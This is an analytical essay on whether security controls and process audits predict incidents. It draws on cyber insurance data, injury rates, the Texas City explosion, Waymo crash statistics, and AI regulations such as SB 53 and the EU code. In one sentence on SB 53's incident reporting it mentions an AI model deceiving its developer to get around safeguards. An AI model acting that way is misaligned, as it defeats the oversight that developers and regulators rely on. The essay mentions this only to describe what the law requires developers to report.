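Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), put this problem into a general causal model. As von Skarczinski and colleagues describe it, the model relates harm to threat, exposure and security. Threat, meaning the attackers' activity, causes harm. Exposure amplifies the effect of threat on harm, since a larger firm offers more ways in and more worth stealing, and security reduces that effect. Researchers can't observe threat, exposure or security directly, so they have to infer each from several indicators.

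Woods and Böhme warn that simple statistics can make security spending, or even installing updates, appear to go with more break-ins. Suppose, for example, that half of 1,000 firms are highly exposed, and that a control lowers the chance of an incident by 10 percentage points at every firm that has it. Highly exposed firms know they are at risk, so 80% of them have the control, compared with 20% of the others.

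| | Firms with the control | Firms without it | Incident rate with the control | Incident rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed | 400 | 100 | 30% | 40% |
| Less exposed | 100 | 400 | 5% | 15% |
| All firms | 500 | 500 | 25% | 20% |

The control helps in each row for a single type of firm. It seems to do harm in the bottom row because most firms with the control are highly exposed and most firms without it are not.

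The size of the error follows from a standard formula for a variable missing from a regression:

observed gap = β + γδ

Here β is the control's real effect (−10 points), γ is the effect of high exposure (+25 points), and δ is the difference in the share of highly exposed firms between those with the control and those without (80% − 20% = 0.6). The observed gap is −10 + 25 × 0.6 = +5 points. If exposure influenced firms' choices less, so that δ was only 0.2, the gap would be −5 points and the control would look half as effective as it is. (The example adds the effects together for simplicity. In Woods and Böhme's model exposure multiplies the effect of threat, so a control would prevent more incidents at exposed firms.)

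Differences in threat can also create a misleading link between controls and incidents. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* mentions financial firms, which invest in the best controls but suffer many attacks because criminals target them more.

This bias would make the insurers' findings understate the benefit of controls. Marsh McLennan compared firms of all sizes, so if larger firms had more of the controls, its ratios should have come out too low. Its ten top-ranked controls still scored above 1.5. But good management biases the ratios upward, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

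Woods and Böhme report that security indicators help explain who gets compromised once a study accounts for threat and exposure, especially if it uses several indicators. This is the main theoretical answer to the sceptics, but it can also become an excuse, because anyone can blame an unwelcome result on some exposure the researchers didn't measure. The Canadian study adjusted for size, industry and about 20 digital practices and still found no clear benefit from any of the ten technologies.

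### Incidents that nobody notices

Measured incident rates also depend on how well firms detect incidents. Suppose 100 firms without monitoring suffer 20 intrusions a year and notice 40% of them, while 100 firms with monitoring suffer 10 and notice 90%. The first group reports 8 incidents and the second reports 9. Monitoring has halved the number of intrusions, but in a survey the monitored firms would appear to have slightly more. This detection bias also affects software, since a program that many experts examine will have more known flaws than an equally bad one that nobody has checked.

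Scott (2025), in *Counting the Costs*, lists silent failures and underreporting among the reasons data on cyber harm are hard to interpret. Scott also reports that auditors criticised the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy for having no outcome measures. The office responsible for the strategy replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general".

Detection bias affects insurance claims less, because a claim requires a loss and ransomware victims learn of the attack from the ransom demand. This may be one reason why controls look more effective in claims data than in surveys. In the Canadian data, firms that monitored their employees and firms that carried out risk assessments both reported more incidents, as we would expect from detection bias, but neither difference was statistically significant.

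Survey results can also depend on who answers. Von Skarczinski and colleagues found that IT staff rated their firm's security higher than other respondents did, and also reported higher costs for its worst incident. If IT staff answered for some firms and managers for others, better security could appear to go with costlier incidents even if the two were unrelated.

The German study also offers some evidence on reverse causation. Firms attacked more often in the previous year were no more likely to have advanced measures such as penetration tests and simulated failures, once the model accounted for other differences. Among manufacturers, however, firms attacked more often were more likely to have these measures. All 493 firms had suffered an incident that cost them money, so the study can't compare them with firms that hadn't.

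It can show whether security limited the damage. Firms with better basic technical controls and more advanced measures had less downtime and fewer affected systems in their worst incident. Neither the basic controls nor the advanced measures had a separate effect on costs, so any saving came from less downtime and fewer affected systems. Firms with more exposure and more resources had higher costs whatever their controls.

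### The Israeli reply

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to separate the effect of controls from the reasons firms adopt them. They used a survey that Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics ran for its National Cyber Directorate in 2020 and 2021. Firms were legally required to respond, and 81% of the 2,500 surveyed did. The survey asked about 20 controls and whether the firm had needed to handle any cyber attacks in the past 12 months.

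Gandal and colleagues analysed the 993 firms that knew about security guidance the Directorate had issued in June 2017. On average these firms had 15 of the 20 controls, and 46% had handled an attack.

In an ordinary regression, each additional control was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident (coefficient +0.023, standard error 0.003). A firm with 18 controls would therefore have an 11.5-point higher chance than a similar firm with 13. The association remained after adjusting for exposure, as measured by number of employees, revenue, industry and several kinds of online activity. Firms may have added controls after an attack, noticed more attacks because they had more controls, or attracted criminals for reasons the survey missed.

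To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many controls firms have but affects incidents in no other way. For example, if the government gave free security software to firms chosen by lottery, winning the lottery would be a good instrument. Winners and losers would otherwise be alike, so any difference in their incidents would have to come from the software.

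Israel held no such lottery, so Gandal and colleagues used firms' own reports of whether they had implemented the 2017 guidance. Of the 993 firms, 384 said they had done so fully. The guidance came out about two years before the incident count began, so firms that acted on it early would have had their controls in place by then.

The group averages are enough for a simple version of the calculation:

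| | Fully followed the guidance (384 firms) | Followed it partly or not at all (609 firms) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled an incident | 42% | 49% | −7 points |
| Average number of controls | 15.8 | 14.7 | +1.1 |

If the additional 1.1 controls fully explain the 7-point gap, each control lowers the chance of an incident by about 6.4 points (7 ÷ 1.1). The full calculation adjusts for exposure and gives a reduction of 4.7 points per control (a coefficient of −0.047), so the sign has reversed.

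The standard error is 0.028, ten times as large as in the ordinary regression, because the estimate now uses only the small difference in controls between the two groups. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points fewer incidents per control to 1 point more. The p-value is 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Gandal and colleagues note that the result is significant at 0.05 in a one-tailed test, which tests only for a reduction, but a one-tailed test is hard to justify when the ordinary regression had pointed to an increase.

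### From 80% to 42%

Gandal and colleagues estimate that, for large firms with high revenue, online sales and cloud services, having six basic controls in place lowers the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The six are a strong password policy, regular updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption.

The model estimates the 38-point drop as an average effect across the whole sample and then subtracts it from the large firms' 80%, rather than comparing these large firms with each other. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5.

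The model also applies the same drop to every firm. Its coefficients give a firm with none of the listed risk factors a 26% chance of an incident without all six controls and an impossible minus 12% with them. Linear models like this one can give a reasonable average and still be wrong at the extremes, so the estimate may also be wrong for the riskiest firms. The direction of the effect is more believable than its estimated size of 38 points.

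The estimated effect is smaller for larger sets of controls. Having 18 controls instead of 13 lowers the same firms' chance of an incident from 81% to 58%, or from 76% to 58% in another model that keeps probabilities between 0 and 1.

### Is following guidance a fair instrument?

The instrument is related to the number of controls, as it has to be. After adjusting for other differences, firms that fully followed the guidance had 1.24 more controls. The standard measure of an instrument's strength was about 26, well above the traditional minimum of 10.

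A firm's answer about whether it had implemented the guidance also has to affect incidents only through the controls, which is much harder to believe. The guidance is more than 140 pages long, and Gandal and colleagues do not assume that firms which said they had implemented it followed every instruction. They treat the answer as a sign of "vigilance", a general concern about security. They consider it reasonable to assume that vigilance reduces incidents only by leading firms to adopt controls from the survey's list.

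But a vigilant firm probably does other things as well. It may configure its controls more carefully, respond faster to warnings and hire better staff, none of which shows up in a count of yes answers. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes a ransomware study that provides some evidence that such differences matter. In that study, 69% of victims with MFA paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it. MFA does not help a firm restore its files, so the difference more likely reflects how well the firms were run.

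If vigilance lowers incidents in these ways, the calculation wrongly counts that reduction as an effect of the controls. The error is large because the two groups differ by only about one control. If careful management accounts for 4 of the 7 points in the simple version, the remaining 3 points, divided by 1.1, give 2.7 points per control instead of 6.4. If management accounts for all 7, the controls have no effect.

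Firms that fully followed the guidance were also less likely to be international (41%, against 47% of the others), and the regression does not adjust for this. International firms may attract more attacks, which could explain a little of the gap.

Gandal and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an incident. They argue that this would make controls look less effective than they are, so their estimate is conservative. They are right about this bias, but the bias from vigilance makes controls look more effective than they are.

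Among firms with all six basic controls, 47% of those that fully followed the guidance had an incident, against 65% of those that did not. Among firms missing at least one of the six, the figures were 38% and 41%. Gandal and colleagues suggest the 65% is high because firms that had all six controls without fully following the guidance may have installed them after an attack. The same numbers could also appear if firms that followed the guidance used their controls better. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it did not record when firms adopted each control.

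Whichever explanation is right, firms with all six controls had more incidents than firms without them, whether they followed the guidance (47% against 38%) or not (65% against 41%). An outsider who saw only the checklist would have been wrong to expect fewer incidents at the firms with all six. If Gandal and colleagues are right about the cause, the six controls reduce incidents but still predict more of them. An insurer that gave discounts for the six controls would then be charging more to the firms with fewer incidents.

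### What counts as an incident

The survey's question about incidents covers any attack the firm had to handle, whether or not it succeeded. A firm whose security team spots and stops an intruder answers yes, as does a firm that loses its customer records. Detection bias could therefore explain much of the positive link in the ordinary regression. It could also affect the comparison based on the guidance, because vigilant firms probably notice more attempts. Controls would then be more effective than the estimate implies.

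Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident said it had harmed them, or roughly 46 of the 993 firms in the study. Gandal and colleagues considered this too few to analyse, and suggest that firms find it hard to estimate their costs. Their result therefore concerns how often firms have to deal with attacks, while an insurer cares about the few attacks that cause losses. Controls could reduce the two by different amounts.

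The study also uses the number of controls as a measure of a firm's overall security, and draws no conclusions about individual controls. This is consistent with the work of Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, who found groups of indicators more informative than single ones. An assessor would do better to consider all the answers together than to give much weight to any one of them.

### Hospitals, timing and symbolic adoption

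Gandal and colleagues had to infer when firms adopted their controls. Research on American hospitals shows that knowing the timing can change the findings. Angst and colleagues (2017), as summarised by Gandal and colleagues, found that hospitals which invested more in security were more likely to have had a data breach. Kwon and Johnson (2014) separated investments made before any breach from those made afterwards. Using a proportional hazards model, which estimates how a factor changes the chance of a breach at each point in time, they found that hospitals which invested before a breach were less likely to have one later.

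The two results are compatible, because incidents could lead organisations to add controls, which would produce the first result even if early spending works. Kwon and Johnson's approach accounts for this better than a one-year survey can, but it doesn't rule out that hospitals that invest before anything goes wrong have better managers, who would have prevented some breaches anyway.

Besides reverse causation, symbolic adoption could explain the finding of Angst and colleagues, whose paper examines how institutional factors affect the value of security spending. Symbolic adoption means taking on a practice for appearances without changing how staff work. Hospitals face pressure from regulators, patients and peers to show that they take security seriously, and some may respond by buying monitoring software that nobody watches or writing a policy that nobody reads. Their spending would go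 up while their risk stayed the same.

If reverse causation alone explains why controls and incidents rise together, investments that hospitals make before a breach should help, as Kwon and Johnson found. If symbolic adoption is common, many of those early investments should fail too, and only hospitals that use what they bought should benefit. Kwon and Johnson's result suggests that early investment was not mainly symbolic, but the benefit they found is an average, so many hospitals could still have gained nothing.

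Symbolic adoption is the harder problem for an outside assessor. An insurer can ask when a firm installed a control and whether it has had an attack since. But a symbolic adopter, such as the company that never switched its EDR to blocking mode, can answer truthfully without revealing that the control is not fully in use.

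## The view that process must stand in where serious incidents are rare

Insurers and sceptics disagree about what incident data show, but both have plenty of incidents to count. Almost a tenth of the firms in Marsh McLennan's study had a cyber event in one year, and nearly half of the Israeli firms had handled an attack. A third view concerns harms that are too rare to count, such as a refinery explosion or an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. Its proponents argue that an assessor can learn almost nothing from a few years without a disaster, and so has very little evidence besides process. They can hold this view without believing that controls predict disasters especially well.

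### How little a clean record shows

Suppose a developer has the same unknown chance *p* of a catastrophe each year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of *n* years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run that long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. After no incidents in *n* trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

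If ten AI developers each go five years without a catastrophe, they have 50 clean firm-years between them, which puts the upper bound on each developer's risk at about 6% a year. If each developer's risk were that high, there would be a 45% chance of at least one catastrophe in the industry each year. Lowering the bound to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 clean firm-years, or 300 years for ten developers.

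Even this is optimistic. Because developers replace their models every few months, much of a five-year record covers systems that nobody uses any more. They also train their models in similar ways, so a shared flaw could make ten companies count as fewer than ten independent trials.

Finding out whether a control works takes more data, because it means comparing two groups. Suppose that firms with the control have a serious incident in 1% of years and firms without it in 2%. The usual formula for the number of firm-years needed in each group is:

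*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 firm-years in each group. The researchers would expect about 23 incidents in one group and 46 in the other.

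| Yearly incident rates | Firm-years needed per group | Time needed with 20 developers, half in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 | 20 years |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | 230 years |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 | 2,350 years |

Cyber insurers can make such comparisons because they have thousands of clients. At-Bay's 100,000 policy years are more than 20 times the combined total needed for the two groups in the table's middle row. At a generous count, 20 companies train the most capable AI models. Even the easiest comparison in the table would take them 20 years, which is too long to wait.

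Aviation regulators have the same problem. They expect any failure that would bring down an airliner to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this from experience would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously. Regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence about how the manufacturer specified, reviewed and tested the flight software. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), agreed that testing could not establish rates this low, but argued that evidence of good development practice couldn't either, because nobody knew how much any given practice reduced the failure rate.

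An AI developer can get more trials by testing the model directly. If a model refuses all of 10,000 requests for help with a weapon, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03% per request. At that rate, an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts might still succeed about three times. The bound also holds only if the test requests are like the ones attackers will try, and attackers look for requests the testers did not think of.

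### Injury rates are mostly noise

Ordinary workplace injuries are much more common than catastrophes, but a single company may still have too few to measure its safety by. American companies calculate a total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid for every 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Clients use the rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to judge their managers.

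Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, calculated how much the rate can vary by chance. A company that works 100,000 hours without a recordable injury could have a true rate as high as 7.68, about twice the average for American construction. (The rule of three gives 6, but the researchers used a two-sided interval, which has a higher upper limit.) A company with one injury in 200,000 hours could have a true rate anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, the increase is well within chance, though its managers may think that safety has got worse. To measure a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year.

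The researchers also analysed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They fitted a model to each company's past injury rates and tested how well it predicted later ones. They concluded that changes in the rate were 96% to 98% random, and that a company's past rate predicted later rates reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. By then most companies have changed their management, safety programme or line of business, so the rate no longer describes the same organisation.

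The finding is only that the rate is a poor guide to one company's safety over the periods for which people usually use it. Companies may still have some control over accidents, and some may be safer than others. Two companies could have very different long-run rates even if both have monthly figures that move mostly at random.

Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between the injury rate and deaths, and concluded that the two have different causes. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because comparing rare incidents takes a lot of data and ten companies have few deaths. The study could easily have missed a real association.

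Noisy injury rates are a problem for process-based assurance too. The researchers acknowledge using TRIR in their earlier work to identify the most effective safety practices. If a single company's rate is mostly noise, studies of safety practices need data from many companies or long periods to produce a trustworthy checklist.

One response is to measure something more frequent. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes an alternative to injury rates based on hazards with enough energy to kill, such as work at height or a suspended load. An assessor visits a site and records how many of these hazards have an adequate control. If 30 out of 40 do, the site scores 75%, and one visit produces 40 observations at a site that may have no injuries all year. The score still measures process, though, and showing that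 sites with higher scores have fewer deaths would again take a very large sample.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published its final report two years later. While restarting a unit after maintenance, workers pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and a backup alarm had failed. Liquid overflowed through relief valves into an old vent stack and shot out of the top. The vapour probably ignited when a nearby diesel truck backfired. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent equipment.

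Texas City had a very low rate of personal injuries, which BP took as a sign that the refinery was safe. But the rate mostly measured common accidents such as falls, and preventing these does little to stop a tower from overfilling. BP also counted a death the same as any other injury, so the 23 deaths at the refinery in the previous 30 years barely affected the figure. A separate panel that examined safety at BP's American refineries also concluded that relying on injury rates had given BP "a false sense of confidence", according to a summary by the Department of Energy (2007).

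The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on workplaces where they were high, and so paid less attention to rare but catastrophic accidents. It had inspected Texas City several times, mainly after deaths, without identifying the danger. After the explosion, its inspectors found 301 "egregious willful" violations, and BP paid a $21 million fine.

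This is a strong argument against using injury rates to judge the risk of a major accident, but it gives less support to process-based assurance, because BP's own process checks had also failed. CSB found a "check the box" mentality in which staff signed off safety steps they had not completed. They had ticked off the safety analysis for the trailers without any significant study of the hazards, marked an out-of-date start-up procedure as current, and ticked critical steps in that procedure that nobody had carried out. An assessor who read only the paperwork would have found most of it in order.

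Other records did show the danger. The vent stack had released flammable material eight times before, and BP investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups. By the end of 2004, BP had completed only a third of the actions recommended by its own incident investigations. The earlier releases and high liquid levels were outcomes that occurred much more often than explosions. Unlike falls, they were also the kinds of events that led to the eventual accident.

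CSB recommends tracking both near misses like these and whether staff complete safety work on time. Its retrospective on the disaster, CSB (2025), covers the standards for such indicators. One disaster can't show how well the indicators predict accidents, since investigators already knew the outcome when they looked for warning signs. Other refineries may have had similar warnings and never exploded.

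### Driverless cars

Cars crash often enough for assessors to judge a driverless system by its crash record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its number of crashes with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
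|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

(Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the other figures are calculated from these.) Three serious crashes is a small number, but it is far below the 58 estimated for human drivers. If the human estimate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, about 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show that Waymo's rate was lower, and Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week.

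The estimate for human drivers is not exact. Waymo adjusts it for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, because the mileage data are too coarse. For crashes with any injury, it adds an allowance for those not reported to the police. Waymo has a stake in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers.

Independent researchers have also found a large difference. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The researchers used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries,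 close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. By city, they had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The researchers could do this only for Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and no other company in the study had volunteered its figures. Cruise, a competitor, had 50 police-reportable crashes in the data, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that is high for the distance its cars drove.

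Even Waymo's record is too short for a reliable comparison of death rates. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research organisation RAND, put the American road death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on their rate would still be about 1.1 per 100 million. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

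Crash data also arrive too late to help Waymo decide whether to release a new version of its software. Waymo makes that decision using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to drive on public roads. The evidence includes direct tests of the software as well as evidence about process. In one test, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if its software had been driving. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Waymo later uses its crash record to check whether its safety case was right. AI developers have no equivalent check on their judgements about catastrophes.

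### The FDA's attempt to certify developers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews medical software one product at a time. In 2017, it began a pilot to test whether it could judge the developer first. It chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily, and planned to assess each on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a culture of finding problems early. A company that did well could bring lower-risk software to market with a shorter review, or none.

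The FDA intended process to replace outcomes only in part. Certified companies would have had to monitor how their products performed in real use, which might have revealed a weak product from a well-run company. Waymo similarly makes a judgement before release and then checks it against experience.

The pilot ended in 2022 without a working certification scheme. In its final report, the FDA said it could not implement the approach under existing law. It could not require participants to provide more information than the law already required of any manufacturer. If it approved a new type of device through the pilot, it also could not reserve that approval route for certified companies. The FDA had only a few products to try the method on, and it concluded that Congress would need to pass legislation for a new approach.

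So the pilot failed mostly for legal reasons, and it did not settle whether good developers make safer software. To find out, the FDA would have needed to follow many products from high- and low-scoring companies and compare how often the products failed. Nine volunteers, several of them large and well-known companies, could not have provided that comparison.

### What AI laws and standards check

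The rules for advanced AI also mostly concern developers' processes, though they differ in how much they require anyone to find out about a system's behaviour.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, requires the least. It describes a management system for organisations that build or use AI. Auditors check that the organisation has an AI policy, has made people responsible for it, assesses risks and effects on the public, and reviews its own performance. The organisation must monitor its systems, but it chooses what to measure and sets its own targets. Two certified companies could therefore have very different failure rates.

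California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company releasing a new model must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the law doesn't require models to achieve any particular result.

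SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, so the state will have some data on outcomes. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if nobody is hurt. Such reports could play the same role as the earlier releases at Texas City. But the law doesn't require developers to report how much people use their models, so the state will have the same problem IIHS had with Cruise. If one developer files ten reports and another files two, the difference could be due to safety, use or monitoring.

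New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has passed a comparable law, SB 315, which will also require annual independent audits from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in any state. Independent audits improve on self-attestation because they might catch the kind of false sign-off that CSB found at Texas City. But confirming that a developer follows its procedures would not show that the procedures prevent catastrophes.

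The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, goes further in testing behaviour. Developers can sign it to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must test their models for these risks, bring in independent evaluators in many cases, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. The code therefore combines process with outcome assessment, but it has no common pass mark because each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and has to justify its choice.

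### How insurers assess AI

Some insurers test AI systems themselves or ask others to do so. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers insurance for AI agents, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. To be certified, a company must show that it has certain policies and technical safeguards, and its agent must undergo adversarial tests, repeated at least quarterly. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold cover that pays out if an AI product performs worse than its provider promised. Before offering this cover, it examines how the model performs on test data.

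These insurers can rely on tests because the failures they cover are mostly common. If a customer-service agent gives a wrong answer 2% of the time, 1,000 test questions will produce about 20 errors, enough for a rough estimate. The same 1,000 questions would be almost useless for estimating the rate of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

Insurers have not agreed on a general approach to AI risk. The Royal Gazette quotes an executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asking whether to estimate the frequency and cost of claims from lawsuits, or to "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Insurers price most risks the first way, but it requires a history of claims, which does not yet exist for AI.

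Gallagher Re published a report on the second option in June 2026. Its head of cyber security, Pocock, argues that insurers need to understand how AI models behave in practice and that testing methods will have to improve significantly. Developers mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that measure what a model can do. Gallagher Re criticizes these tests for focusing on performance rather than failure, according to Global Reinsurance. A model that scores 90% on a benchmark might make small, obvious mistakes in the other 10% or confident, expensive ones, and an insurer would need to know which. Rosanes (2026) explains in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* that reinsurers without this information add a margin for uncertainty to their prices.

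Pocock is also concerned about access. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model because the model can find and exploit software flaws. Restricting a model like this may reduce misuse, but it also keeps out independent testers. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) explains that insurers then have to price a risk they cannot examine. They must depend on the developer's account of its safeguards and test results, much as cyber insurers depend on applicants' questionnaires.

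## Does having a control matter, or how fully it is deployed?

Two firms can truthfully say they have the same control and still be protected to very different degrees. Woods and Seymour concluded in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. If so, some of the weak results for controls may arise because studies measured whether firms had a control instead of how they implemented it.

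Controls also differ in whether they reduce frequency, which is how often a firm has an incident, or severity, which is how much each incident costs. Expected loss is frequency multiplied by severity. A firm with a 2% yearly chance of a £500,000 ransomware attack has an expected loss of £10,000 a year. Either MFA that halved the frequency or backups that halved the cost would reduce this to £5,000. But a study that only counts incidents would find a signal strength of 2 for MFA and 1 for backups, the same as for a control with no effect.

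A firm that contains an attack cheaply may never make an insurance claim. Daniel Woods, who works for Coalition, makes this point in Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, a summary of a podcast interview. Coalition probably doesn't hear from clients who click on a malicious link and then stop the infection themselves. A control that only limits damage can therefore reduce the number of claims, so a drop in claims doesn't necessarily mean that a control prevented attacks.

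### MFA protects accounts better than firms

Microsoft runs the login system for hundreds of millions of business accounts, so its researchers can study multifactor authentication (MFA) at the level of individual accounts. Meyer, Burt and colleagues estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) that MFA reduces the risk of compromise by 99.22%.

The researchers started with accounts that Microsoft had reviewed for suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists examined a sample of the logs and found 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without it. Reviewers see only a small fraction of all break-ins, so the researchers estimated that fraction from random samples of accounts and scaled up the counts. This gave about 59,000 compromised accounts with MFA, or 0.0079% of all accounts with MFA, and about 7.1 million without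 it, or 1.0071% of all accounts without MFA. The risk reduction is 1 − (0.0079 ÷ 1.0071), or 99.22%.

The exact size of the reduction depends heavily on the scaling. The researchers estimated that reviewers had caught about 2.6% of the compromises among accounts with MFA and 0.2% among the others. If reviewers had caught the same share in both groups, the reduction would be about 91%. Organisations that use MFA may also be more careful in other ways.

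In a second analysis, which doesn't rely on comparing the two groups, Meyer and colleagues took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and found 7,861 with MFA where an attacker had tried to use the stolen password. These attackers would presumably have got in without MFA, and MFA stopped 98.6% of them. Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of cases and Microsoft's authenticator app in just under 1%. Microsoft sells the product it was testing, but this result would be hard to explain if MFA were ineffective.

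MFA works less well against determined attackers. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which extra login checks stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks.

Marsh McLennan's 2023 results for whole firms are far weaker:

| Where the firm requires MFA | Signal strength |
|---|---|
| All remote logins | 1.25 |
| All administrator access | 0.85 |
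| Access to the most critical data or systems | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.44 |

A signal strength of 1.44 means 31% fewer events. Microsoft's estimate would be about 127 on the same scale, or about 99% fewer events. Firms that required MFA for administrators had about 18% more events than firms that did not.

### Why the firm-level figures are so low

Woods and Seymour suggest a possible explanation, which is that Marsh McLennan may have larger clients, who face more capable criminals. But even if every attack were targeted and MFA stopped only 76% of them, the signal strength would still be about 4.2 (1 ÷ 0.24).

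Gaps in coverage could have a larger effect. The table below applies Microsoft's two compromise rates to a firm with 1,000 accounts, treating each account as independent.

| Accounts with MFA | Expected compromises in five months | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 5.1 | 99% |
| 95% | 0.58 | 44% |
| 99% | 0.18 | 16% |
| 100% | 0.08 | 8% |

A half-finished MFA roll-out halves the number of compromised accounts but barely changes the firm's chance of having at least one. Attackers also look for unprotected accounts, so the last few without MFA matter more than the table shows. Most compromised accounts never lead to an insurance claim, so the table's figures are not estimates of claim rates. According to Woods, firms that say they enforce MFA often have gaps, including accounts that can't use it.

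Coverage alone doesn't easily explain the ratios below 1, though. Marsh McLennan attributes the 0.85 ratio to firms that require MFA *only* for administrators, but the firms that answered yes to the question behind that ratio included firms with MFA everywhere.

Suppose the 1.44 compares firms with all three requirements to all other firms. For 1.44 and 0.85 both to be right, firms that required MFA for administrators but had a gap elsewhere must have had more events than firms that did not require it for administrators at all. This invented example comes close to both ratios, using the study's overall event rate of 9.6%:

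| | Firms | Events | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three requirements | 500 | 39 | 7.8% |
| Administrators covered, gap elsewhere | 300 | 40 | 13.3% |
| Administrators not covered | 200 | 17 | 8.5% |

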